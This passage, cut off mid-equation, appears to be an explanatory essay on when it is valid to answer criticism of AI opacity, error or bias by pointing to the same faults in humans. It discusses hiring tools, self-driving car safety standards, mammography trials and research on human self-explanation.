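# When comparing AI opacity or error to human opacity or error is a valid argument

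## What the comparison with humans claims and what it can prove

Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) commonly object that nobody can tell why a system decided as it did, that the system makes mistakes, or that it treats some groups worse than others. A common reply is that people have the same faults. Doctors cannot fully explain their diagnoses, engineers bring down websites with a mistyped command, and recruiters prefer some names to others. The human comparison is this reply, used as a reason to discount the AI system's fault. Whether it succeeds depends on what the speaker is trying to prove, which speakers seldom state.

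### One reply in three debates

In the debate about interpretability, or whether people can find out how an AI system arrives at its outputs, some reply that brains are black boxes too, meaning that anyone can observe their inputs and outputs but their inner workings are hidden. *Why We Shouldn't Fear AI in Healthcare* (Pande, 2020), an essay first published in The New York Times, describes a doctor whose patient asks how she reached a diagnosis. She can mention some of the data she used, but she cannot say exactly which studies, lessons from her mentors and shared experiences combined into her judgement, and she may never have been aware of some of what influenced her. Pande concluded that AI is no less transparent than medicine has always been. He also argued that AI is more transparent, because engineers can audit and probe a model in ways that nobody can probe a brain.

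The essay is about opacity, the degree to which observers cannot tell why a human or machine made a decision. The doctor's answer to her patient is a self-explanation, the account that a person or an AI system gives of the reasons for its own decision. A self-explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision. A sincere but false self-explanation is a confabulation. Pande's doctor gives an incomplete account at best, and she may be confabulating.

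When AI is criticised as unreliable, one reply is that people make mistakes too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave this reply in May 2025 when reporters asked about hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models sometimes produce. Business Today (2025) quoted him as suspecting that models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways". He cited tests in which Anthropic's Claude models beat people on factual quizzes. Not long before, according to the Indian news site Madhyamam, Anthropic's legal team had apologised for a wrong citation that Claude had put into a court filing. Quiz results are weak evidence about legal drafting. Amodei also conceded that models' errors differ in kind from people's, and a lower error rate would not remove that difference.

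In hiring, a common reply to complaints about biased AI is that recruiters are prejudiced too. Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers, must face a California lawsuit alleging discrimination by race, age and disability, according to the OECD's *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Discrimination in Job Screening* (2026). In *4 myths about AI in hiring, debunked*, Sloyan (2026), who builds AI hiring tools, acknowledged that litigation against Workday makes headlines but replied, "The biggest source of bias in hiring is still humans." Sloyan added that over 99.9% of recent employment discrimination claims concerned human bias. That share proves little, because people made nearly all hiring decisions until recently and rejected applicants often cannot find out that software rejected them. Claims against software would therefore be scarce whether or not it was fair.

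### Why the makers of a neural network cannot simply read it

It may seem odd that a machine could be opaque to the engineers who built it. The explanation lies in how a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, comes about. A network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

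y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output y becomes an input to units in the next layer. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the weights, usually starting from random values. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The engineers end up with weights that work but no explanation of why they work.

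Simpler models do not have this problem. In a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, each weight belongs to a named input such as income, so its sign and size show how that input affects the prediction. A weight deep inside a network multiplies the output of another unit, and its effect depends on all the weights around it. Data Skeptic's *Human beings are the ultimate black boxes* grants that one could trace any decision of a network in full, as arithmetic, but likens the result to a physicist's account of the Second World War that describes electrons and protons and never mentions politics. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* recounts how Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, first ran into the difficulty of interpreting a network in 1991, while teaching a computer to steer a Humvee.

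Data Skeptic nevertheless sides with Pande, because an auditor can save a model's exact state and replay its decision later, which nobody can do with a judge. This holds only if the operator has kept the right version and settings and gives the auditor access. Networks and people are therefore opaque in different ways. Engineers have complete access to a network's mechanism but little explanation of what it does, while a colleague's neurons are inaccessible but the colleague can give an explanation in words, which may or may not be faithful.

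Some opacity comes from a company's secrecy rather than from neural networks. Facts about the human brain may put a network's complexity in perspective, but they don't excuse that secrecy. The Washington Post's *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (2019) reports that HireVue, which sells video-interview software, gave outsiders only a limited view of its scoring system, both to protect its trade secrets and because it did not always know how the system picked out future top performers. In SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, Jenny Yang, a former member of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, made a similar complaint about the whole industry, saying that vendors do not disclose how inputs lead to a decision.

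### Three conclusions and their premises

A speaker who says "people are like that too" may want to show that the critic is inconsistent, that the AI system is acceptable, or that the system is better than what it would replace. These are separate conclusions and need separate premises. For the charge of inconsistency the speaker needs the following:

1. The critic rejects the AI system because of a certain fault.
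2. People who do the same work have that fault to at least the same degree.
3. The critic accepts those people's decisions.
4. No relevant difference between the people and the system justifies treating them differently.

If all four premises are true, the critic applies a double standard, which means asking more of one decision-maker than of another without a relevant difference between them. People usually disagree most about the fourth premise. The third is easy to overlook, but it is false of many critics, who object to human prejudice as much as to machine prejudice.

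Showing that the system is acceptable takes more, and the critic drops out of the argument:

1. The system has the fault to no greater degree than people who do the same work.
2. That degree of the fault is acceptable in those people.
3. Whatever makes it acceptable in them is also present in the case of the system.
4. The system has no other fault serious enough to rule it out.

In *Fear the Black Box*, a direct reply to Pande's essay, Berjon rejected two assumptions that the essay left unstated: that AI opacity is of the same nature as the opacity of human intelligence, and that opacity alone determines whether to trust a decision-maker. The medical profession expects a doctor to retrace her reasoning in meaningful steps that a third party could reproduce, not to report which neurons fired. Her colleagues can then find the step at which she went wrong. If her diagnosis is surprising, she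 has to give arguments that could persuade them. When a machine-learning system produces a surprising diagnosis, it can be hard to tell whether it is a brilliant insight or the result of a bug.

Pande could answer that the doctor's stated steps may not be the ones she took. If so, colleagues who inspect them will not find the true source of her mistake. But they can still check whether the findings she cites support the diagnosis, even if her explanation is a confabulation, so part of Berjon's objection still holds. Hill makes a different objection to the inference in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replying to the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues. Hill argues that even if an AI system is as transparent as a person, its hidden processes may be more dangerous.

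The claim that the system is better than what it would replace has a different shape again:

1. Without the system, particular people working under particular conditions would make the decisions.
2. Counting everything that matters, the system's decisions turn out better than theirs.

The first premise compares an AI system with a human baseline, meaning particular people working under particular conditions. The argument doesn't require the system and the people to be equally flawed. A system could be more opaque than a doctor and still be the better choice because it misses fewer cancers. Even if the system is better than the present arrangement, the conclusion that it should be used also requires that no other available option, such as retrained staff or staff working with the system, is better still. The better of two options may also be unacceptable if both are bad and nobody has to pick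 one.

### Why a critic's inconsistency does not clear the system

Suppose the charge of inconsistency is correct, and the critic condemns an AI system for a fault but excuses the same fault in people. The critic must then change something, but the argument does not determine what. The critic could accept the system or stop excusing the people. Sendhil Mullainathan, a University of Chicago researcher who has measured bias in both algorithms and people, leans toward the second option in *Keeping Algorithms Fair* (Communications of the ACM). He holds that each discovery of a biased algorithm is a reason to worry about the algorithm and an even better reason to worry about how people decide. Likewise, a patient who learns that doctors cannot fully account for their diagnoses could ask for better records from doctors and keep asking for them from software.

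The premise that the human fault is acceptable is also questionable. Om Malik, a technology writer and investor, wrote in April 2026 that "We forgive human error as if it were weather" while treating machine error as heresy. Yet his essay lists many practices people have developed to deal with human error, including incident reports, security audits and penetration tests, in which hired attackers look for weaknesses. About two weeks later, *What’s wrong in my thinking about Errors?* (Malik, 2026) summarised an objection from Courtney Nash of the Resilience in Software Foundation that people do not forgive human error but use the label to close an investigation, usually by scapegoating the operator. A reader who had investigated mining accidents added that "worker put an arm in the machine" was never an acceptable finding. Investigators had to ask whether the guard was missing or damaged,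 or whether workers had removed it because it made the job too difficult.

Licensed professions have more safeguards. Medical schools train doctors, boards license them, senior colleagues supervise them, and patients can complain, seek a second opinion or sue. Much of this serves accountability, meaning that someone must answer for a decision, put it right and bear the consequences. The public accepts fallible doctors who work under these safeguards, so a vendor who cites only the doctors' fallibility leaves the safeguards out of the comparison. Berjon's essay ends with the argument that if brains and software are interchangeable as decision-makers, the safeguards around them should be interchangeable too. Safeguards can be weaker in practice than on paper, as Nash's complaint about scapegoats implies. Where they are, the human fault was not acceptable to begin with, and an AI system that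 matches it is not thereby worth using.

A degree of error that is tolerable in scattered individuals may not be tolerable in a tool that they all share. Suppose recruiters at three firms each wrongly turn away one good applicant in ten. If they err independently, all three turn away the same good applicant in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand, cases. If the firms instead share one screening tool with the same error rate, and it always gives the same applicant the same verdict, a good applicant fails at all three in one case in ten. Each decision is as accurate as before, but the errors are now correlated, meaning that they fall on the same cases more often than independent errors would. The one in a thousand is the independence baseline, the amount of agreement expected from independent errors, and correlation is measured against it. Monoculture is the state in which many decision-makers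 rely on the same or similar algorithms, and systemic rejection is the rejection of one applicant by every organisation they apply to. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, who study both in hiring, describe AI screening tools as pervasively adopted, highly consequential and opaque to the public.

### "You too" and the comparison of alternatives

*Tu quoque* is the fallacy of answering a charge with "you too". A smoker who warns a child about cigarettes may be a hypocrite, but cigarettes are still harmful. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, counts the textbook version as a fallacy of relevance but argues that many charges of hypocrisy are indirectly relevant. They can cast doubt on the speaker's sincerity or competence, or suggest that the speaker's proposal is impractical. The last point applies readily to AI, since a demand for complete explanation may need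 revising if no doctor, judge or recruiter has ever met it.

In *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, Lumer (2011) summarizes the traditional view that such replies are legitimate requests for the other side to make its position coherent, but not good arguments. According to Barceló Aspeitia (2020), in *Whataboutisms and Inconsistency*, accusing someone of applying a principle selectively may also express a suspicion that their stated reasons are not the real ones. For example, a recruiter who attacks a screening tool as opaque while defending gut feeling may mainly fear losing their job. Knowing this is useful, but the tool may still be opaque.

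For O’Connell (2020), in *Whataboutery*, the "what about" reply, so far as it is a fallacy at all, is a red herring. HireVue's exchange with its critics in 2019 contains something close to one. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, called the product "pseudoscience" for judging workers by their facial movements and tone of voice. Loren Larsen, HireVue's chief technology officer, called the thinking of human recruiters the "ultimate black box". That may be true, but it is no evidence that a face reveals a good employee. (Larsen also said that the science backed him up, which would have been the relevant answer. HireVue later dropped the facial analysis.)

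The same words can be a good argument when somebody has to choose. In later work, Aikin and John Casey treat "what about" replies as claims about whether a person has assessed the total evidence or drawn the right contrast. In a choice between a recruiter and a tool, the recruiter's record is part of the total evidence. One way to tell the two uses apart is to suppose that the critic had never held any opinion about people. A charge of hypocrisy would then fail, but a comparison of alternatives, such as one between the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers, would be no weaker.

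Mullainathan's *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019) makes a legitimate comparison of this kind, based on two studies he co-wrote. In one, researchers sent employers fictitious résumés and found that a white-sounding name raised interview callbacks by 50 percent. In the other, they examined an algorithm that allocates extra health care and found that it underestimated black patients' needs because it used past spending as a stand-in for sickness. The résumé study took months of covert work and could not show that any one firm was at fault. Testing the algorithm was a matter of statistical analysis, and the team soon built a prototype of a fix. Mullainathan infers that bias is easier to discover and repair in algorithms than in people. His conclusion is conditional on "proper regulation", including stored data and trained auditors, which he says does not yet exist.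 The argument depends heavily on this condition, since his team could test the algorithm only because it had access. In the same year, HireVue declined to make its system available for an independent audit.

### A hiring decision

A firm is deciding whether an AI tool should replace its recruiters in scoring recorded interviews with job applicants. An employee objects that the tool is biased and that nobody can explain its scores. A manager replies that the recruiters are also biased and cannot explain their scores either.

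The manager's reply is valid as a charge of inconsistency if the employee has been content with the recruiters' gut feeling and can't name a relevant difference between that and the AI. The employee can resolve the inconsistency by asking for an audit of both. If the employee was already asking for that, the charge is wrong.

The reply does not adequately defend the tool. The manager needs a standard, for example that scores predict performance at work, that equally able applicants from different groups score equally well, and that a rejected applicant can get a mistake corrected. Prejudice among recruiters does not show that the tool meets any of these requirements, and it may count against the tool. *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (Logg, 2019) traces the bias in an Amazon hiring algorithm to the company's past hiring decisions, which Amazon used to build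 it. Logg advises correcting the people who decide, since going back to their judgement would not solve the problem. But if a tool learned from prejudiced recruiters, their prejudice is a reason to expect the tool to be prejudiced too.

To show that the tool is better than the recruiters, the manager needs data on both. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with over 3,000 applicants for real technology jobs. A widely used commercial tool and four professional recruiters scored the same 1,019 interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher in the tool's shortlists than in the recruiters', and the share of applicants from underrepresented racial minorities was over 7 points higher. The tool's scores were generally at least twice as predictive of applicants' success in the labour market a year later, measured by new jobs,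 employment and seniority. This is good evidence for the manager, but it concerns success in the wider labour market, not performance in this firm's job. Also, the tool scored only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to recordings, so recruiters might gain part of its advantage by reading transcripts.

The choice of baseline could reverse the conclusion. In the same experiment, 85% of applicants in a control group without an interview confirmed their interest in the job. Among applicants invited to a live online interview, 68% took part, though that group had only 94 people. Among those asked to record answers alone, 40% finished, and the rate was 5.1 percentage points lower for women than for men. Telling applicants that AI would do the scoring made no statistically significant difference. A firm that already records interviews would therefore lose few applicants by switching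 to AI scoring, but one that had to give up live interviews to use the tool might lose many, including well-qualified ones, before the tool scored anybody.

### The order of checks

To show only that a critic is inconsistent, it is enough to establish that humans and AI have the fault equally and to find no relevant difference between them. An argument that a system is acceptable, or better than what it would replace, has to pass every check below. A reply that fails one of them may still support a narrower conclusion.

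1. **Write out the conclusion.** Decide whether the reply concerns the critic, the system's fitness for use, or a choice between the system and something else.
2. **Choose the human baseline.** Name the people and their working conditions, including their tools. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, people routinely extend their thinking with instruments, software and records, so an unaided mind and an isolated algorithm are the wrong pair.
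3. **Compare the same kind of opacity.** Set self-explanations beside self-explanations and access to the mechanism beside access to the mechanism. Then ask whether equal opacity justifies equal standards.
4. **Compare the same kind of error.** Rates are not enough. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders, asks which errors are tolerable in which circumstances and how to control them. Software that misses decisive evidence in hours of video may cost a client the case, and catching the miss would mean watching all the footage.
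5. **Check for correlated errors and scale.** Find out how many decisions depend on the same system, and whether a person whom it fails once can expect a different result elsewhere.
6. **Compare bias.** Measure it in both on the same cases, and find out whether the system learned from the people it would replace.
7. **Check accountability.** Establish who must answer for a wrong decision, and whether the person it harmed can get it corrected.

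## Choosing the human baseline

A vendor who says a system reads mammograms "better than radiologists" may have compared it with one radiologist or with two who check each other's work. The same system can do better than one radiologist but worse than the pair, so anyone comparing AI with humans should choose the human baseline before seeing the scores.

### The real alternative or an ideal

When the choice is between an AI system and its alternatives, the baseline is whatever would happen without the system. That may be a hurried expert or a waiting list, and is seldom a rested expert with plenty of time. Comparing the system with a doctor whom patients couldn't see anyway shows that the system has faults, but not that patients would be better off without it. Judging whether the system is fit for use, however, requires someone to set a standard, often that of a good practitioner.

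British law on self-driving cars contains both baselines. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare principles for assessing whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Under section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), these must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without the vehicles. A car can meet one aim and miss the other. A car that drives better than most people but worse than careful ones would reduce crashes if it replaced typical drivers, but it would miss the first aim. A car as safe as a careful driver would meet the first aim, but it could make the roads more dangerous if its passengers would otherwise have taken the train.

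### The average, the expert or the careful practitioner

Average human performance can obscure large differences between individuals. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an AI system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists, which means that more than a third of them were at least as good. A clinic deciding whether to buy the system should compare it with its own radiologists.

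An average can also include conduct that nobody accepts. The UK government says in *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation on the safety principles, that average drivers include people who can drive well but don't always take care, as well as people who are distracted, impaired or drunk. Suppose, for illustration, that careful drivers cover 95% of all miles and crash once per million miles, while drunk or distracted drivers cover the other 5% and crash ten times as often. The average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 crashes per million miles. A self-driving car that crashes 1.2 times per million miles would crash 17% less often than the average driver but 20% more often than a careful one.

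The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, put forward three possible standards for self-driving vehicles: as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The government's draft adopts the careful and competent driver as the minimum. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this unambitious, given what the vehicles can do. The government answers that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that a stricter test would probably delay the vehicles and their expected safety benefits.

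The safety of careful and competent drivers is also hard to measure, because crash statistics cover all drivers. The government rejected a numerical target because there are too few self-driving cars in Britain for statistically significant results, and because crash figures would be available only after it had authorised a vehicle. Most of its ten draft principles instead describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. It reasons that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. This inference is weaker for a machine than for a person. An examiner who watches a learner handle a busy junction can assume that the learner would also recognise a fallen tree, but a car that handles the junction well may not recognise the tree.

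Under the tenth principle, comparisons with human drivers should use comparable places and circumstances, and British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. The government cites the low crash rates of the American robotaxi company Waymo in support of its approach, but that evidence comes from US roads and mostly from comparisons with ordinary drivers. In *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly's transport committee said it was unconvinced that such results would carry over to London.

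The principles are not yet in force. The consultation ran until September 2026, and the government expects the full framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). Both Houses of Parliament must first approve the statement, which was still a draft when MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November. A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened in May, but Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator had completed even the first stage in London by early September. The self-driving Uber cars that began taking paying passengers there on 3 September carry a licensed driver, who remains legally responsible for the journey.

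*IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that the Institute of the Motor Industry objects to the draft rules because they set no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. A standard modelled on one good driver can easily leave such people out, although the car's safety depends on them.

### One person or an institution

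Human decisions often involve several people. An appeals court may correct a judge's mistake, and a second radiologist may spot what the first one missed. If the baseline is a single person, it omits the institution's ways of catching that person's errors.

Swedish breast screening uses double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's mammograms. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that the second reader at Karolinska University Hospital can see the first one's decision. If either flags an examination, two radiologists discuss it and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

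In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 women who attend screening have breast cancer. An AI system working alone finds 85 of the cancers, and a radiologist working alone finds 80. Each wrongly recalls 300 healthy women, so the AI system is better.

Suppose a second radiologist of equal skill reads the same scans. A tumour that is hard to see is hard for both, so together they miss more than the 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cancers they would miss if their errors were independent. Suppose the second finds half of the 20 cancers the first missed, so that together they flag 90. Each also flags 300 healthy women, with 100 in common, for a total of 500. After discussing the cases, they clear 200 of these women and mistakenly dismiss two of the cancers.

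| Who reads (invented figures) | Cancers found, of 100 | Healthy women recalled | Readings by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 80 | 300 | 10,000 |
| AI system alone | 85 | 300 | 0 |
| Two radiologists, with discussion | 88 | 300 | 20,000, plus 590 discussions |

The same AI system, which finds 85 cancers, finds five more than one radiologist but three fewer than two readers. The relevant baseline is 88 for a clinic that has two readers and can keep them, and 80 for a clinic that can find only one radiologist.

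A large Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), used the institution's standard procedure as its human baseline. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the other group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. Because a radiologist read every examination, the trial did not test AI working alone.

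*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports rates of 6.4 and 5.0 for the whole trial. False positives did not rise significantly, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%.

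Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect and that are found before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the interval's upper limit, an 18% increase, is just within that margin. The result does not establish that AI support lowers the rate. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

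Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. The rates above give almost the same values: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5% and 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%. The gain came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. AI support found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but only 0.21 fewer appeared afterwards, so many of the extra cancers might not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and longer follow-up would be needed to tell. Still, MASAI is good evidence that a screening programme like Sweden's can adopt this arrangement with far less reading and no loss of accuracy.

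### People working alone or with AI help

A manager who wants to replace staff with software should compare it with staff using the software, if they could use it, and not only with staff working unaided. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, tested several arrangements on the same women. One radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). The intervals overlap. On these figures AI alone roughly matches two radiologists, but that is not enough to justify dispensing with radiologists, because one radiologist with AI did at least as well, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that ScreenTrustCAD found two radiologists plus AI superior to conventional double reading.

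AI-STREAM had a lower baseline because it took place in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each examination. In that study, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM into an average improvement of 13%, but advises against using that number because the three studies addressed different questions. A hospital with double reading would learn little from that average, which partly reflects the benefit of helping a lone reader.

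A human baseline can also include AI help without the researchers noticing. If a company pays people online to answer test questions and some of them paste the questions into a chatbot, their scores no longer measure what people can do alone.

### The same information, tools and time

A like-for-like comparison of ability should meet these conditions:

1. Both sides judge the same cases, and the cases resemble those the system will meet in use.
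2. Both have the same information, such as a patient's earlier mammograms.
3. Both may give the same answers, including "none of these" or "I don't know".
4. Both have comparable time, instructions, practice and tools, and the people have a reason to try.
5. The correct answers come from a source that favours neither side, such as a biopsy or a later outcome.

When the comparison is meant to inform a choice between options, some of these conditions can be relaxed, and each side should work as it would in practice. Radiologists, unlike software, get tired. Letting them rest before every image would test their skill more fairly but predict less accurately what happens in a clinic. In the hiring experiment, the recruiters had recordings and the AI tool had transcripts, so the results are better evidence about which arrangement selects stronger candidates than about who is the better judge of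 the same material.

### An inflated picture of people

Critics of AI sometimes use a human baseline that no human meets. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this anthropofabulation, which means scoring nonhumans against an exaggerated picture of human ability drawn from introspection or cultural tradition instead of evidence. Buckner takes the lesson from animal research, in which psychologists have compared children who sat on a familiar caregiver's lap with chimpanzees who faced strangers behind Plexiglas, and overlooked how much the children's surroundings helped them.

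Buckner considers the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do. A standard way of training a network to recognise objects uses ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images in more than 20,000 categories, whereas an infant seems to learn what a new toy looks like from a single encounter. Buckner objects to counting that encounter as one example. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images per second, so ten minutes of play contain 6,000 to 7,200 views of the toy, many from different angles. The brain then replays memories during sleep and daydreaming, and may also make up variations. Recordings from sleeping rats show them exploring maze routes they never took while awake. Buckner concludes that the ten minutes might fairly count as tens of thousands of examples. By comparison, ImageNet has an average of no more than 700 images per category.

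Buckner's count is disputable, and he grants that it is hard to decide which features of human perception to include. Thousands of views of one toy are much more alike than 700 photographs of different objects, and a fair count would also have to include the many passes that training usually makes through the same photographs. Still, the critic's figure of one example is clearly too low.

Neural networks confidently label some meaningless patterns as familiar objects. The networks had to pick a label from a list, whereas people can normally say that a pattern is nothing in particular. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a list of candidate labels, the participants predicted the networks' labels with high accuracy. The networks' mistake had looked alien partly because people and networks had been allowed different answers.

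Buckner argues against the claim that neural networks work in a fundamentally different way from human minds. He does not argue that they are fit for any particular job, so a vendor would need more than his conclusion to show that its product is. He accepts, for instance, that images altered to fool a network remain a security threat.

### A weak baseline

The opposite error is to choose a human baseline that is too weak, which makes the AI look better by comparison. A company could test its software against hurried or untrained people labelling medical images, then announce "human-level" performance when the software beats them. The bias can also be less obvious. *ESR Essentials* describes a systematic review of 16 studies of AI in mammography that measured performance by AUC, the probability of rating a randomly chosen image with cancer as more suspicious than one without. An AUC of 0.5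 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In reader studies, where radiologists assess a set of images for research, AI scored 0.87 on standard mammograms and the radiologists scored 0.81. When researchers instead used radiologists' decisions from actual screening, AI and radiologists performed about equally.

A likely explanation is that radiologists do worse in reader studies than at work. No patient depends on their answers, the sets usually contain far more cancers than normal screening does, and some of the usual records may be missing. But past screening decisions are also a biased baseline, because they determined which women had further tests. If the AI system flags a cancer that the radiologists missed, the study may count that as a false alarm unless the cancer is found later. MASAI avoided this problem by randomly assigning women to two groups whose scans were read in different ways, and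 following both groups.

Unequal tools can produce an even larger advantage. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 language models written versions of 13 psychological tests and compared the results with published data on people. One test involved repeating lists of digits. On nine-digit lists, the models averaged 75% and the people 33%. But the digits stayed visible to the models, while the people had to remember them. The researchers warn that the scores are not estimates of memory capacity.

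In the same test, models averaged 61% and people 96% at repeating three digits in reverse order, even though the models could still see the digits. An unequal comparison can therefore be good evidence when the side with the advantage loses. The system that outperformed 61% of radiologists had no access to earlier mammograms, so its result is more impressive if the radiologists did.

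## Comparing what people and AI systems can say about their own reasons

Testing people and software on the same cases can show which is right more often, but not which is more opaque, because "opaque" has several meanings and a recruiter may be opaque in one sense but not another.

### Four things that may be opaque

Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant who has a two-year gap in her work history. An observer may be unable to tell:

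- the mechanism, meaning the physical or computational steps that produced the rejection, such as which neurons fired
- the factors that drove the decision, for instance whether the recruiter would have accepted the same applicant without the gap
- the stated reasons, either because the recruiter gives none or because nobody knows whether they are faithful
- future behaviour, such as what the recruiter will do with the next applicant who has a gap

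Screening software can be opaque in the same four ways. Understanding a recruiter or a program in one of these ways does not guarantee understanding it in the others. A colleague may correctly predict that the recruiter will reject anyone with an employment gap without knowing why. An engineer with a complete record of a network's arithmetic may be unable to tell whether the gap affected the decision.

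It is a mistake to compare one kind of opacity in people with a different kind in machines. The claim "A doctor can explain her diagnosis, but nobody knows what a network's millions of weights are doing" compares a doctor's stated reasons with a machine's mechanism. The doctor doesn't know what her neurons are doing either, and a language model can also produce reasons in fluent English. Defenders of AI make the opposite mistake if they compare engineers' access to every weight with a doctor's incomplete account of her reasons.

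Most of the evidence is about stated reasons. To find out whether a self-explanation is faithful, researchers must establish what caused the decision without relying on the explanation. They usually change one thing and see whether the decision changes.

### What people can report about their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reported asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it. Since the pairs were identical, position is the likely cause of the overall pattern. It may not explain any particular person's choice, because some would have picked the same pair wherever it was placed.

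In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named examples of various things. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, made a student more likely to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students could recall the word pairs but almost never cited them as a reason. They said instead that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box. Some were probably right, since about half the expected answers would have come without the cue.

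People also credit influences that had no effect. When 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, a passage about a baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact. Yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact, and students who had read a version without it made similar predictions. Nisbett and Wilson infer that people explain themselves much as an outsider would, by picking a plausible cause. On this view, people's explanations are accurate when the true cause is plausible and easy to notice.

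The two psychologists openly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results do not measure how often people explain themselves wrongly in ordinary life. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that those who treat the stocking experiment as proof that introspection is untrustworthy are mistaken about what introspection should be about.

Experiments on "choice blindness" make it easier to catch a false explanation. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which people chose which of two women's faces they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenters used a card trick to swap the photographs, then asked participants to explain why they had chosen the face they had rejected. Participants reported no more than 26% of the swaps, including those they mentioned only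 in interviews afterwards. In a later experiment, one participant praised the big eyes and shapely mouth of a woman they had just turned down. Explanations of swapped choices were as specific, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones. A listener therefore cannot pick out the false explanations by how they sound, although this similarity does not make the explanations of real choices false.

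Many participants may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs on a screen and made eight swaps per person. Participants objected to 56.4% of the swaps on the spot. Once told about the trick, they identified most of the rest, bringing the total to 92.1%, and they rarely picked out a trial without a swap. Their pupils had widened at swapped pictures, including many they had not objected to. The combined total was lower, at 71.7%, for 23 people shown black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original experiment.

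Ten of the 41 never objected, and eight of those said they had given reasons for the swapped pictures anyway. If they knew they had chosen the other picture, their reasons were insincere rather than confabulated. People may therefore know their own choices better than the early experiments suggested. But an insincere explanation is as misleading as a confabulated one to someone who has to rely on it.

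More direct evidence that people can know their reasons comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, which a table described by nine attributes. On the standard model of such choices, a person gives each attribute a weight w and prefers the option with the higher total value

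V = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

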